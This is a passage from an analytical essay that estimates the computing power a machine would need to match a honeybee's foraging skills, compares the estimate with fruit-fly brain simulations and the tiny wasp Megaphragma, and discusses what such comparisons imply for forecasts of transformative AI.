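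Finding the way and learning the surroundings must use the same design within each column. The low values assume the ant route-memory circuit, which learns a view in a single pass and here takes in ten views a second. The high values assume Bee-Nav's attention network, which runs three times a second and learns a place in ten minutes. Mixing the two designs in one column would be invalid because the attention network needs more compute to learn than the ant circuit does.

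### What lowers the total

A bee never walks and flies at the same time, so a machine needs only enough compute for the bee's most demanding moment, not enough to do both at once.

| Activity | Low, FLOP/s | High, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for flowers and choosing one | 7e7 | 1.2e10 |
| Learning the surroundings in flight | 3e7 | 1.0e10 |
| Flying home | 6e7 | 2.0e9 |
| Walking and dancing in the hive | 2e7 | 1.3e9 |

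Counting only the busiest activity lowers both totals by about 40%. Some learning could also be left until night. Bee-Nav's attention network needed about 5e12 FLOP to learn a place, which is only 2e8 FLOP/s if spread over eight hours. But a forager has to find its way back to the hive on the same day, so it must do some of its learning before dark.

Several tasks also start from the same image, so a machine could avoid some repeated computation by detecting edges once and using them to recognise flowers, identify landmarks and detect movement. Bees seem to do something similar. *Arthropod spatial cognition* reports that about 430,000 of a worker's roughly 810,000 neurons are in the optic lobes, which process what the eyes see before other regions use it.

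Sharing would reduce this budget only a little, though. Even if every other part needed no compute, the machine would still have to run its most demanding program, which takes 2.8e7 FLOP/s in the low column and 1.0e10 in the high one. Perfect sharing could therefore reduce the low sum by a factor of four at most, and the high sum by a factor of two. The columns differ by a factor of about 200, so the choice of model for each task matters far more than the rule for combining them.

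### What raises it

The budget leaves out landing, cleaning the antennae, collecting pollen, escaping from spiders and much else. Most of these are ways of moving, and a bee performs them one at a time. If each needed a controller as large as the simulated fly's flight controller, 20 more would take up about 13 megabytes of memory but wouldn't raise peak compute.

Skills that have to run constantly are a bigger problem. A foraging bee presumably watches for predators while it looks for flowers. If spotting predators took a second network as large as the one for flowers, the high total would rise from 1.2e10 to 2.2e10 FLOP/s.

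The machine also has to work in all the conditions a bee meets. Bee-Nav's network needed nine times as much compute in an open field as in an arena, and the drone was still less reliable than the specification requires. The same increase for recognising flowers would bring the high total to about 9e10 FLOP/s. Ninefold may not be the right allowance, because it comes from one robot and a better-designed network might need no increase.

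The budget has no figure for choosing what to do next, which could in principle need more compute than everything else. A recent robot suggests that at least some of these choices need very little.

### One machine with several skills

Earlier insect-inspired robots mostly demonstrated one or two skills. Sahabot and AntBot kept track of the way home by path integration. Gattaux's robot found home by sight, but only after people had driven it around to collect images. *Emergent Control of Ant Learning Walks in a Mobile Robot* (Misiek, Philippides and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that switches on its own between exploring, learning and turning back.

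Before they begin to forage, desert ants make a series of short walks around the nest to learn what the surroundings look like. The robot copies this using two estimates of the direction home, one from path integration and one from a visual compass. The compass is a network modelled on the mushroom body that takes panoramic pictures of 100 by 100 pixels, and it is trained using the path integration estimates as the correct answers. When the two estimates disagree, the robot slows down, spirals, turns on the spot to look around and soon goes home, but when they agree, it goes faster, straighter and farther.

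Misiek and colleagues tested six separately trained copies of the program over 44 learning walks on a lawn with trees and buildings nearby. The average disagreement fell from 86.5 degrees on the first walk to 35.7 degrees from the fifth onwards. Over the same period, the robot's farthest distance from the nest rose from 4.2 to 15.2 metres, and it turned on the spot less than half as often. When they placed an experienced robot 12 metres from the nest and let it use only the visual compass, its search centred roughly on the nest.

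The robot's program needs very little arithmetic to choose between exploring and returning. It subtracts one angle from another, adds the result to a running total and compares the total with a threshold. Even with some smoothing, doing this ten times a second should take less than 1,000 FLOP/s. A bee's choices are more varied, since it also has to weigh hunger, danger and the quality of different flowers. After each robot test, a person carried the robot back to the exact position of the nest and reset its path integration, and its compass remained noisy. The results are therefore evidence that simple rules can coordinate several navigation skills, but not that the robot navigates as well as an ant.

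An estimator would most like to know how the smallest successful network grows as it takes on more tasks, but nobody seems to have measured this for a set of insect tasks. One of the retina networks that Carlsmith examined suggests that compute can grow much more slowly than the number of outputs. It needs about 2.0e10 FLOP/s to predict the output of a single retinal cell, and by his figures it would need only 2.24e10, or 12% more, for 2,500 cells, because all of them share the early layers. But the experiments usually covered 5 to 15 cells, so the larger figure is an extrapolation. It is also much easier to combine predictions for many similar cells in one network than to combine recognising flowers with landing on them.

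Existing insect models don't settle the matter either. The same-or-different model and Bee-Nav's networks each learned other tasks, but that is only evidence that one design can learn different tasks. To show that one network can do the work of several, experimenters would have to train it on all the tasks and then retest it on the first to check that it had kept the skill.

If training a network on many tasks did make it perform worse, an engineer could instead store a separate program for each task and switch between them. The compute needed at any moment would then be the total for the programs running, plus the compute for switching. Compute therefore need not grow faster than the number of tasks, unless choosing the right program is itself very demanding.

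### The assumption that matters most

The next table changes one high value at a time and recalculates the compute for the busiest activity, which starts at 1.2e10 FLOP/s.

| Part changed | If it needs a tenth as much | If it needs ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising flowers | 1.0e10 | 1.0e11 |
| Learning the surroundings | 1.2e10 | 8e10 |
| Controlling flight | 1.0e10 | 2.6e10 |
| Measuring movement by sight | 1.2e10 | 1.3e10 |
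| Finding the way by sight | 1.2e10 | 1.2e10 |

The total is most sensitive to increases in the compute estimate for recognising flowers. Lowering that estimate alone has little effect, because learning the surroundings then becomes the most demanding task. Cutting both estimates to a tenth reduces the total to about 3e9 FLOP/s.

The estimate for flowers depends on guesses about the size of the network and how many images it must process each second. The four-layer network needs about 1/36 as much compute as the ResNet-12 for the same view. One image a second is probably too few. Carlsmith reports that people can recognise about ten images a second, and Moravec thought flying insects were a few times faster than people. A bee that covers a kilometre in three minutes travels more than five metres a second, so at one image a second it could fly past a whole patch of flowers without seeing it.

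At ten looks a second, the ResNet-12 would bring the total to 1e11 FLOP/s. With the four-layer network, searching for flowers would take only 5e9 FLOP/s, and the total would stay at 1e10 FLOP/s because of the compute needed to learn the surroundings.

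## Checking against neuron-based figures and using the result in forecasts

In the budget, a foraging honeybee needs between 7e7 and 1.2e10 FLOP/s at its busiest moment. Shor's neuron-based range for the same animal is 2e8 to 1.1e12 FLOP/s, with a central value of 1.3e10. The ranges overlap, but ranges this wide would probably overlap even if one of the methods were badly wrong. A more informative check would use a nervous system that researchers have mapped cell by cell and simulated, and the best example is the fruit fly's.

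### Simulating a fly's brain

In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) simulated 127,400 neurons joined by about 50 million synapses. Each model neuron has a voltage that drifts back to −52 millivolts without input. A spike from another cell pushes the voltage up or down in proportion to the number of synapses between the two cells. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires, resets and stays silent for 2.2 milliseconds. The team took nearly all these values from earlier work and adjusted only one, the strength per synapse.

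When the researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to a motor neuron called MN9, which helps a real fly extend its feeding tube. This depended on the actual wiring, because when the researchers shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 responded in only 1 of 100 simulations.

They then used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time. The model had predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its feeding tube, and 10 of them did. It had predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 of them did. The model was therefore correct for 95% of the types, although predicting "no" for every type would have been correct for 87%. Across all 164 testable predictions, 91% were correct, or 84% excluding this experiment.

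The model also identified the main neurons in the circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae. One group of touch-sensitive cells connects directly to a key neuron in that circuit, but the model predicted that activating the group would hardly excite the neuron. Recordings from flies matched this prediction.

These are good results for such a simple model, but they only concern which neurons trigger two short actions. The model had no body and did not simulate flight or learning.

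Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, measured how fast this model runs. They used a version with about 140,000 neurons, and merged all the synapses between the same two cells into one connection, which left 15 million. The program updates every neuron 10,000 times a second. At about five FLOP per update, that takes

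140,000 × 10,000 × 5 = 7e9 FLOP/s

Delivering spikes adds little to this. In the sugar experiment, neurons fired 0.1 times a second on average, so delivering their spikes took about 1.5 million additions a second. Even at 40 spikes a second per neuron, it would take only 600 million.

Shor's central estimates of compute per neuron and per spike imply about 1.6e9 FLOP/s for a fly of this size. The simulation uses between four and five times as much, mainly because of its time step. Wang and colleagues also ran the model with one-millisecond steps, which reduces the arithmetic for the neurons to 7e8 FLOP/s, and got broadly similar firing rates. The simple neuron model therefore needs 50,000 or 5,000 FLOP/s per neuron, depending on the time step, and Shor's 10,000 lies between the two.

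| Simulation | Neurons | Connections | Hardware | Seconds to simulate one second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shiu and colleagues' model, in its original program | 140,000 | 15 million | Ordinary processor | 4.4 to 14 |
| The same model, run by Wang and colleagues | 140,000 | 15 million | 12 Loihi 2 chips | 0.05 to 5.8 |
| Brain and nerve cord, by Ye (2026), in *FPGAFly* | 166,700 | 25.6 million | One reprogrammable chip | 0.87 on average |

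Loihi 2 is an Intel chip designed for networks whose neurons communicate by spikes. The times in the first two rows depend on how active the neurons are, and the low values are for the sugar experiment.

Ye's simulation includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, and runs slightly faster than real time on a single inexpensive chip. This is good evidence that the arithmetic for a whole fly nervous system fits on small hardware, if simple model neurons are enough. But Ye tested the simulation on handwritten digits rather than on anything a fly does. Digit images stimulated the model's visual neurons, and a separately trained program identified 86.9% of the digits correctly from the activity of 554 other neurons.

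That score is a poor test of whether the simulation is faithful. Ye also tried a cruder way of storing each neuron's state, which still scored 87.8% even though it suppressed 63% of the spikes and severely distorted the activity.

### Adding a body

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, released a video of a virtual fly that walked to some food, stopped to clean itself and began to eat. According to the company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the model by Shiu's group served as the brain and exchanged signals with a simulated body every 15 milliseconds. Separate controllers, already trained to imitate real flies, moved the legs. The brain model only steered them, through a few neurons whose effects the team set by hand. Vision had little influence on the fly's behaviour, and the model had almost no learning or internal states such as hunger.

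Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington responded within two weeks of the company's announcement that it had "uploaded" a fly brain, according to The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models*. Their preprint, *The digital sphinx* (2026), describes a simulated fly body connected to the wiring of a roundworm's 302 neurons. The fly walked using trained networks that converted the body's signals into input for the worm's neurons and the neurons' output into leg movements.

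Brunton's team suggested that a randomly connected network would have done just as well as the worm's, because all the learning took place in the translating networks. One reviewer complained that the team had not tested this, and added that copying a short stretch of movement may not be a very complex task. Another reviewer pointed out that worms crawl by rhythmic bending, so their circuits might supply a useful rhythm for walking. Whether or not the worm's circuits helped, a walking body is weak evidence that the simulated brain inside it does what a fly's brain does.

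Simulations of the brain alone also leave out much of the neural circuitry for movement. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, which maps the fly's brain and nerve cord together, shows that sensory neurons mostly influence motor neurons in the same part of the body. Circuits near a leg may therefore handle much of its control, with the brain making adjustments.

The controller that Jin and colleagues based on the fly's wiring allows a more direct comparison of cost, because they tested an ordinary network on the same body and task. Jin and colleagues gave each neuron 32 values and passed signals along the connections four times per decision. If they used all 15 million connections, each decision takes

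15 million × 32 × 4 × 2 = 3.8e9 FLOP

At 500 decisions a second, that is 1.9e12 FLOP/s, more than a thousand times what the ordinary network needs to walk. The extra compute brought better steering in sharp turns. When the researchers rewired the connections at random but kept the number per neuron, this advantage almost disappeared, so the particular wiring matters. But because two controllers for the same task differ a thousandfold in compute, neither figure can safely be treated as the compute that walking requires. The 32 values per neuron were a design choice rather than a measurement from a fly.

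### A wasp smaller than some single cells

Wasps of the genus *Megaphragma* set a limit from the other direction. Adults of one species are a quarter of a millimetre long, about the size of some single-celled organisms. According to *A partial genome assembly of the miniature parasitoid wasp, Megaphragma amalphitanum*, their young develop inside the eggs of thrips, small plant-eating insects, and the adults live for only a few days. In that time a female has to fly, find a plant with thrips and locate their eggs.

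The entomologist Alexey Polilov reported in 2012 that a *Megaphragma* has about 7,400 neurons in its nervous system. At Shor's central estimate of 10,000 FLOP/s per neuron, computing when the neurons fire takes 7e7 FLOP/s. Nobody seems to have published a synapse count, but assuming a thousand synapses per neuron, as Shor does for the bee, the total would be about 1e8 FLOP/s. Her low and high values give totals of about 1e6 and 8e9 FLOP/s.

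The high value for flight in the bee's budget therefore looks too high when compared with the wasp. The simulated fruit fly's flight controller needs 1.6e9 FLOP/s, which is 16 times the central estimate for everything the wasp does. Either real flight control takes much less compute, or a neuron provides much more compute than Shor's central estimate. Flight may also be easier for the wasp to control, because air is effectively thicker for such a small animal and damps its movements. The wasp also doesn't return to a nest, so it can do without much of what a bee needs for navigation.

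Most neurons in the adult wasp *Megaphragma* have no nucleus. *Structure of the Brain of the Smallest Coleoptera* reports that up to 97% of the nuclei break down late in the pupal stage, and puts the adult brain's volume at 0.041 nanolitres. In other insects, the layer of cell bodies takes up about 40% of the brain. That layer evidently contributes little to moment-to-moment behaviour, since *Megaphragma* functions with almost none of it. *Extremely small wasps independently lost the nuclei in the brain neurons* describes the same loss in a second family of tiny wasps, where it evolved independently.

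The wasp gives a further reason not to scale compute by brain volume. A honeybee's brain has about 24,000 times the volume of the wasp's, but its million neurons are only about 135 times as many. Dividing Shor's figure for the bee by the volume ratio gives 5e5 FLOP/s for the wasp, while dividing by the neuron ratio gives 1e8 FLOP/s.

### When the two methods disagree

If a behaviour-based estimate is a hundredth of the neuron-based one, the model behind it may be missing some of the animal's competence. In the fly simulation, for example, even strong sugar stimulation activated only 455 of the 127,400 neurons. A program that extends a feeding tube when it detects sugar but nothing bitter needs a few FLOP per decision. It does a tiny part of what the simulation's 7e9 FLOP/s are for, so comparing the two compute figures would be meaningless.

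The brain may also do work that a machine doesn't need to do. Neurons are noisy, so a brain may use many of them to get one reliable signal. It has to keep working when cells die, and it has to grow from a compact set of genetic instructions. Finally, the estimate of compute per neuron may be wrong. These explanations predict different experimental results.

| Explanation | What an experimenter would see | Evidence so far |
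|---|---|---|
| Missing competence | The machine fails when the conditions or tasks change, and the smallest machine that succeeds is much larger | Bee-Nav's network had to grow ninefold to work in an open field, and still failed on three of ten trips |
| Biological overhead | In a simulation that behaves like the animal, removing or merging many neurons changes nothing it does, even in unfamiliar conditions | None, because no simulation yet behaves like the whole animal |
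| Price per neuron too low | With the same wiring, more detailed neurons predict new experiments better | Shiu and colleagues found errors involving inhibitory and hormone-like signals that their model simplifies or leaves out |
| Price per neuron too high | Simpler neurons or longer time steps predict new experiments equally well | Wang and colleagues got similar firing rates with a tenth as many updates |

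The test for overhead could easily overestimate it by covering too few behaviours. If an experimenter removed half the neurons and tested only feeding, the overhead would look enormous, even though most of the removed neurons may have been for flying or finding a mate. To avoid this, the tests would first have to cover something like the whole honeybee specification.

The opposite disagreement, where the machine needs more compute than the neuron-based estimate, is easier to interpret. Either the machine's software is inefficient or the estimate assumes too little compute per neuron. If an engineer then finds a program that does the same task with less compute, inefficiency was at least part of the explanation.

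### From bees to people

Cotra's central guess for the size of a transformative AI system was 1e16 FLOP/s, ten times Carlsmith's central figure for the human brain. She cited her comparison of bees with vision programs as evidence that brain compute is a sensible basis for such an estimate.

Shor reasoned that if machines need only a thousandth of a bee's compute to sort pictures equally well, a transformative system might need only a thousandth of the human brain's. She divided Carlsmith's range for the human brain, 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s, by a thousand to get 1e10 to 1e14 FLOP/s. Using that range in Cotra's model, with everything else unchanged, moved the median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2035. Shor called this calculation very naive and suggested moving the date only to 2045.

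She also regarded the result as modest support for using brains as a yardstick, since a factor of 1,000 is not large compared with the uncertainty in the brain figures. This is reasonable, but the uncertainty is so large that a very wide range of results would also have counted as support.

Part of her calculation turns out to be simpler than it looks. She divided the human brain's compute by the ratio of bee to network, which is the same as

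size of AI system = network's compute × (human brain ÷ bee brain)

She assumed the same compute per neuron for both brains, so that figure cancels out. Her estimate is therefore the compute used by a network that does part of a bee's job, multiplied by the ratio of human to bee neurons. This is Moravec's method with a bee in place of a retina. The cancellation removes one of the largest uncertainties, provided that bee and human neurons are equivalent to the same amount of compute. The estimate then depends entirely on the network's compute and on whether the scaling is valid.

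The scaling is the weakest step. It treats a transformative system as a very large number of bee-sized image classifiers and assumes the same ratio of brain compute to machine compute for every human ability. In the available comparisons, that ratio varies widely. Shor's central estimate for a bee's whole brain is 130 to 325 times the compute the Bee-Nav drone needs for homing. A fly's brain uses about as much compute as the simulated fly's flight controller alone. For adding two numbers, a person's brain is worse than a computer by a factor of about 1e15. The ratio for writing software or running a laboratory could fall anywhere in this range.

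The last step, converting size into a date, adds assumptions unrelated to insects. Cotra had to estimate how much training a system of a given size would need, how quickly computing would get cheaper and how much companies would spend. In her model, larger networks generally also needed more training examples, so an error in size grew when she converted it into training compute.

### Using the corrected ratio

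Recounting the network's layers reduced the ratio from 1,000 to 20, or to 4 if the network has to process all five pictures. Rerunning Cotra's model would be the proper way to see the effect on the forecast. A rough substitute is to assume that the median date moves by the same number of years for each tenfold change in size. Cotra's central size was 1e16 and the middle of Shor's range is 1e12, so the 15-year shift may correspond to four powers of ten. One of those four comes from dropping Cotra's extra factor of ten, not from the bee estimate. If Shor kept that factor, the shift corresponds to three. The table gives the dates on both assumptions.

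| What the comparison uses | Bee-to-machine ratio | Size, FLOP/s | Approximate median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shor's original estimate | 1,000 | 1e12 | 2035 |
| Same network, recounted, one picture | 20 | 5e13 | 2041 to 2044 |
| Same network, recounted, five pictures | 4 | 2.5e14 | 2044 to 2047 |
| Small network that scores about the same as bees, five pictures | 140 | 7e12 | 2038 to 2039 |
| Whole foraging budget, high | 1 | 9e14 | 2046 to 2050 |
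| Whole foraging budget, low | 190 | 5e12 | 2038 to 2039 |

The sizes in the table leave out Cotra's factor of ten. The last two rows compare the whole budget with the whole brain. This only partly answers Shah's objection that a bee uses its brain for much more than sorting pictures, because the budget has no figure for choosing what to do next.

Correcting the arithmetic removes about 6 to 12 of the 15 years if the forecaster keeps Shor's choice of network, but only 3 or 4 if the forecaster uses the smaller network that matches the bees more closely. Shah's ratio of 20 and median of about 2045 agree with the recount only by coincidence, because he reached them by discounting the original 1,000 for unfairness to bees.

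Estimates of the compute per neuron are too uncertain to show whether the bee or the larger network needs less compute, so the dates are less precise than they look. The bee comparison should barely change the forecast of someone who started without strong views.

### Yudkowsky's objection and Moravec's record

AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that brains and computers use computation so differently that we can't infer when AI will arrive from the date when computers match the brain's number of operations. He compared this to expecting AI to arrive when a computer first used as much power as a brain, about 20 watts. He also pointed out that Moravec had used similar reasoning in 1988 to expect human-level machines around 2010.

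Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, replied that he used Cotra's model mainly to bound the date, not to pinpoint it. If a certain amount of compute would be enough even with existing methods, better methods can only bring the date forward. Someone who accepts this can agree with Yudkowsky that 2050 has no special significance.

The disagreement is partly empirical. If the ratio of machine compute to animal compute were fairly stable across many tasks, brain compute would be informative even though machines and animals use compute differently. Bees were supposed to provide the first comparison. So far, the ratios range from about 1 to several hundred for tasks that insects evolved to do. That range is too wide to predict a date, but much narrower than one might expect from Yudkowsky's argument. However, the sample is small, and the animal compute estimate in every ratio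 is based on a neuron count.

Another test is Moravec's claim in 2000 that the PCs of 1999 matched insect nervous systems. By his figures, such a PC performed about 1e9 operations a second. If a match in compute were enough to predict skills, machines should have acquired most insect abilities soon afterwards.

| Insect skill | Machine that showed it | Year | Running compute, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
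| Path integration | Sahabot, a desert robot | About 2000 | About 5e3 for the summing |
| Sorting pictures as accurately as bees after one example | Four-layer prototypical network | 2017 | 2.8e7 |
| Walking and flying in a simulated fly's body | Controllers by Vaxenburg and colleagues | 2025 | 1.2e9 to 1.6e9 |
| Finding home by sight after a short learning flight | Bee-Nav | 2026 | 4e7 to 1e8 |
| Foraging a kilometre away in unfamiliar country, with 95% safe returns | None known | | |

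Moravec's claim holds up rather well for running compute. A 1999 PC could have run the picture sorter and the homing program, and would have had only slightly too little compute for the simulated fly. But the claim was a poor guide to when machines would have these skills. It was wrong by 18 years for picture sorting and 27 years for homing, and nobody has yet built a machine that forages like a bee.

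Some of the delay was due to a shortage of training compute, which Moravec's ratings left out. Training the simulated fly to walk took roughly 1e18 FLOP, or about 32 years on a computer that performs 1e9 operations a second. But the homing network needed only about 5e12 FLOP to learn a place, which the same computer could have done in less than an hour and a half. That skill had to wait for someone to think of the program, and for lighter sensors and drones. This supports Yudkowsky's view that matching an animal's compute doesn't determine when AI will match its abilities, but it also supports Karnofsky's view, since the compute did turn out to be enough.

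### How better algorithms lower the bound

Each time someone finds a cheaper program for the same task, the upper bound on compute falls, although the insect hasn't changed.

Researchers have measured the speed of this improvement best for language models. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, December 2025) used a different method, which puts the results of many tests on a common scale. Its estimates of progress were higher but broadly consistent with earlier ones.

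The compute needed to match a bee can't keep halving every eight months for long. Starting from the budget's 1.2e10 FLOP/s, it would fall in nine years below the million operations a second needed to read every signal from the bee's eyes. The halving estimates are also for the compute used to train language models, while the bee's budget is for running compute, and the two may not fall at the same rate.

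Image classification gives a more relevant rate. The lighter version of Sum12, from 2026, nearly matches the 2019 ResNet-12 with about a ninth of the compute. At that rate, the compute needed halves every 2.2 years, though this estimate rests on a single pair of networks. Progress might be slower for models within the bee's compute budget because they are all small. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that many of the gains in language models depend on scale, and that small models have benefited much less.

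A bee-to-machine ratio should therefore be given with the date of the network used. The ratio for five pictures is 4 with the 2019 network and about 36 with the 2026 network. A forecaster can't simply put the newer figure into Cotra's model, because that model already assumes that algorithms improve every year after 2020. Doing so would count some of the same improvement twice and make transformative AI seem closer than either piece of evidence implies.
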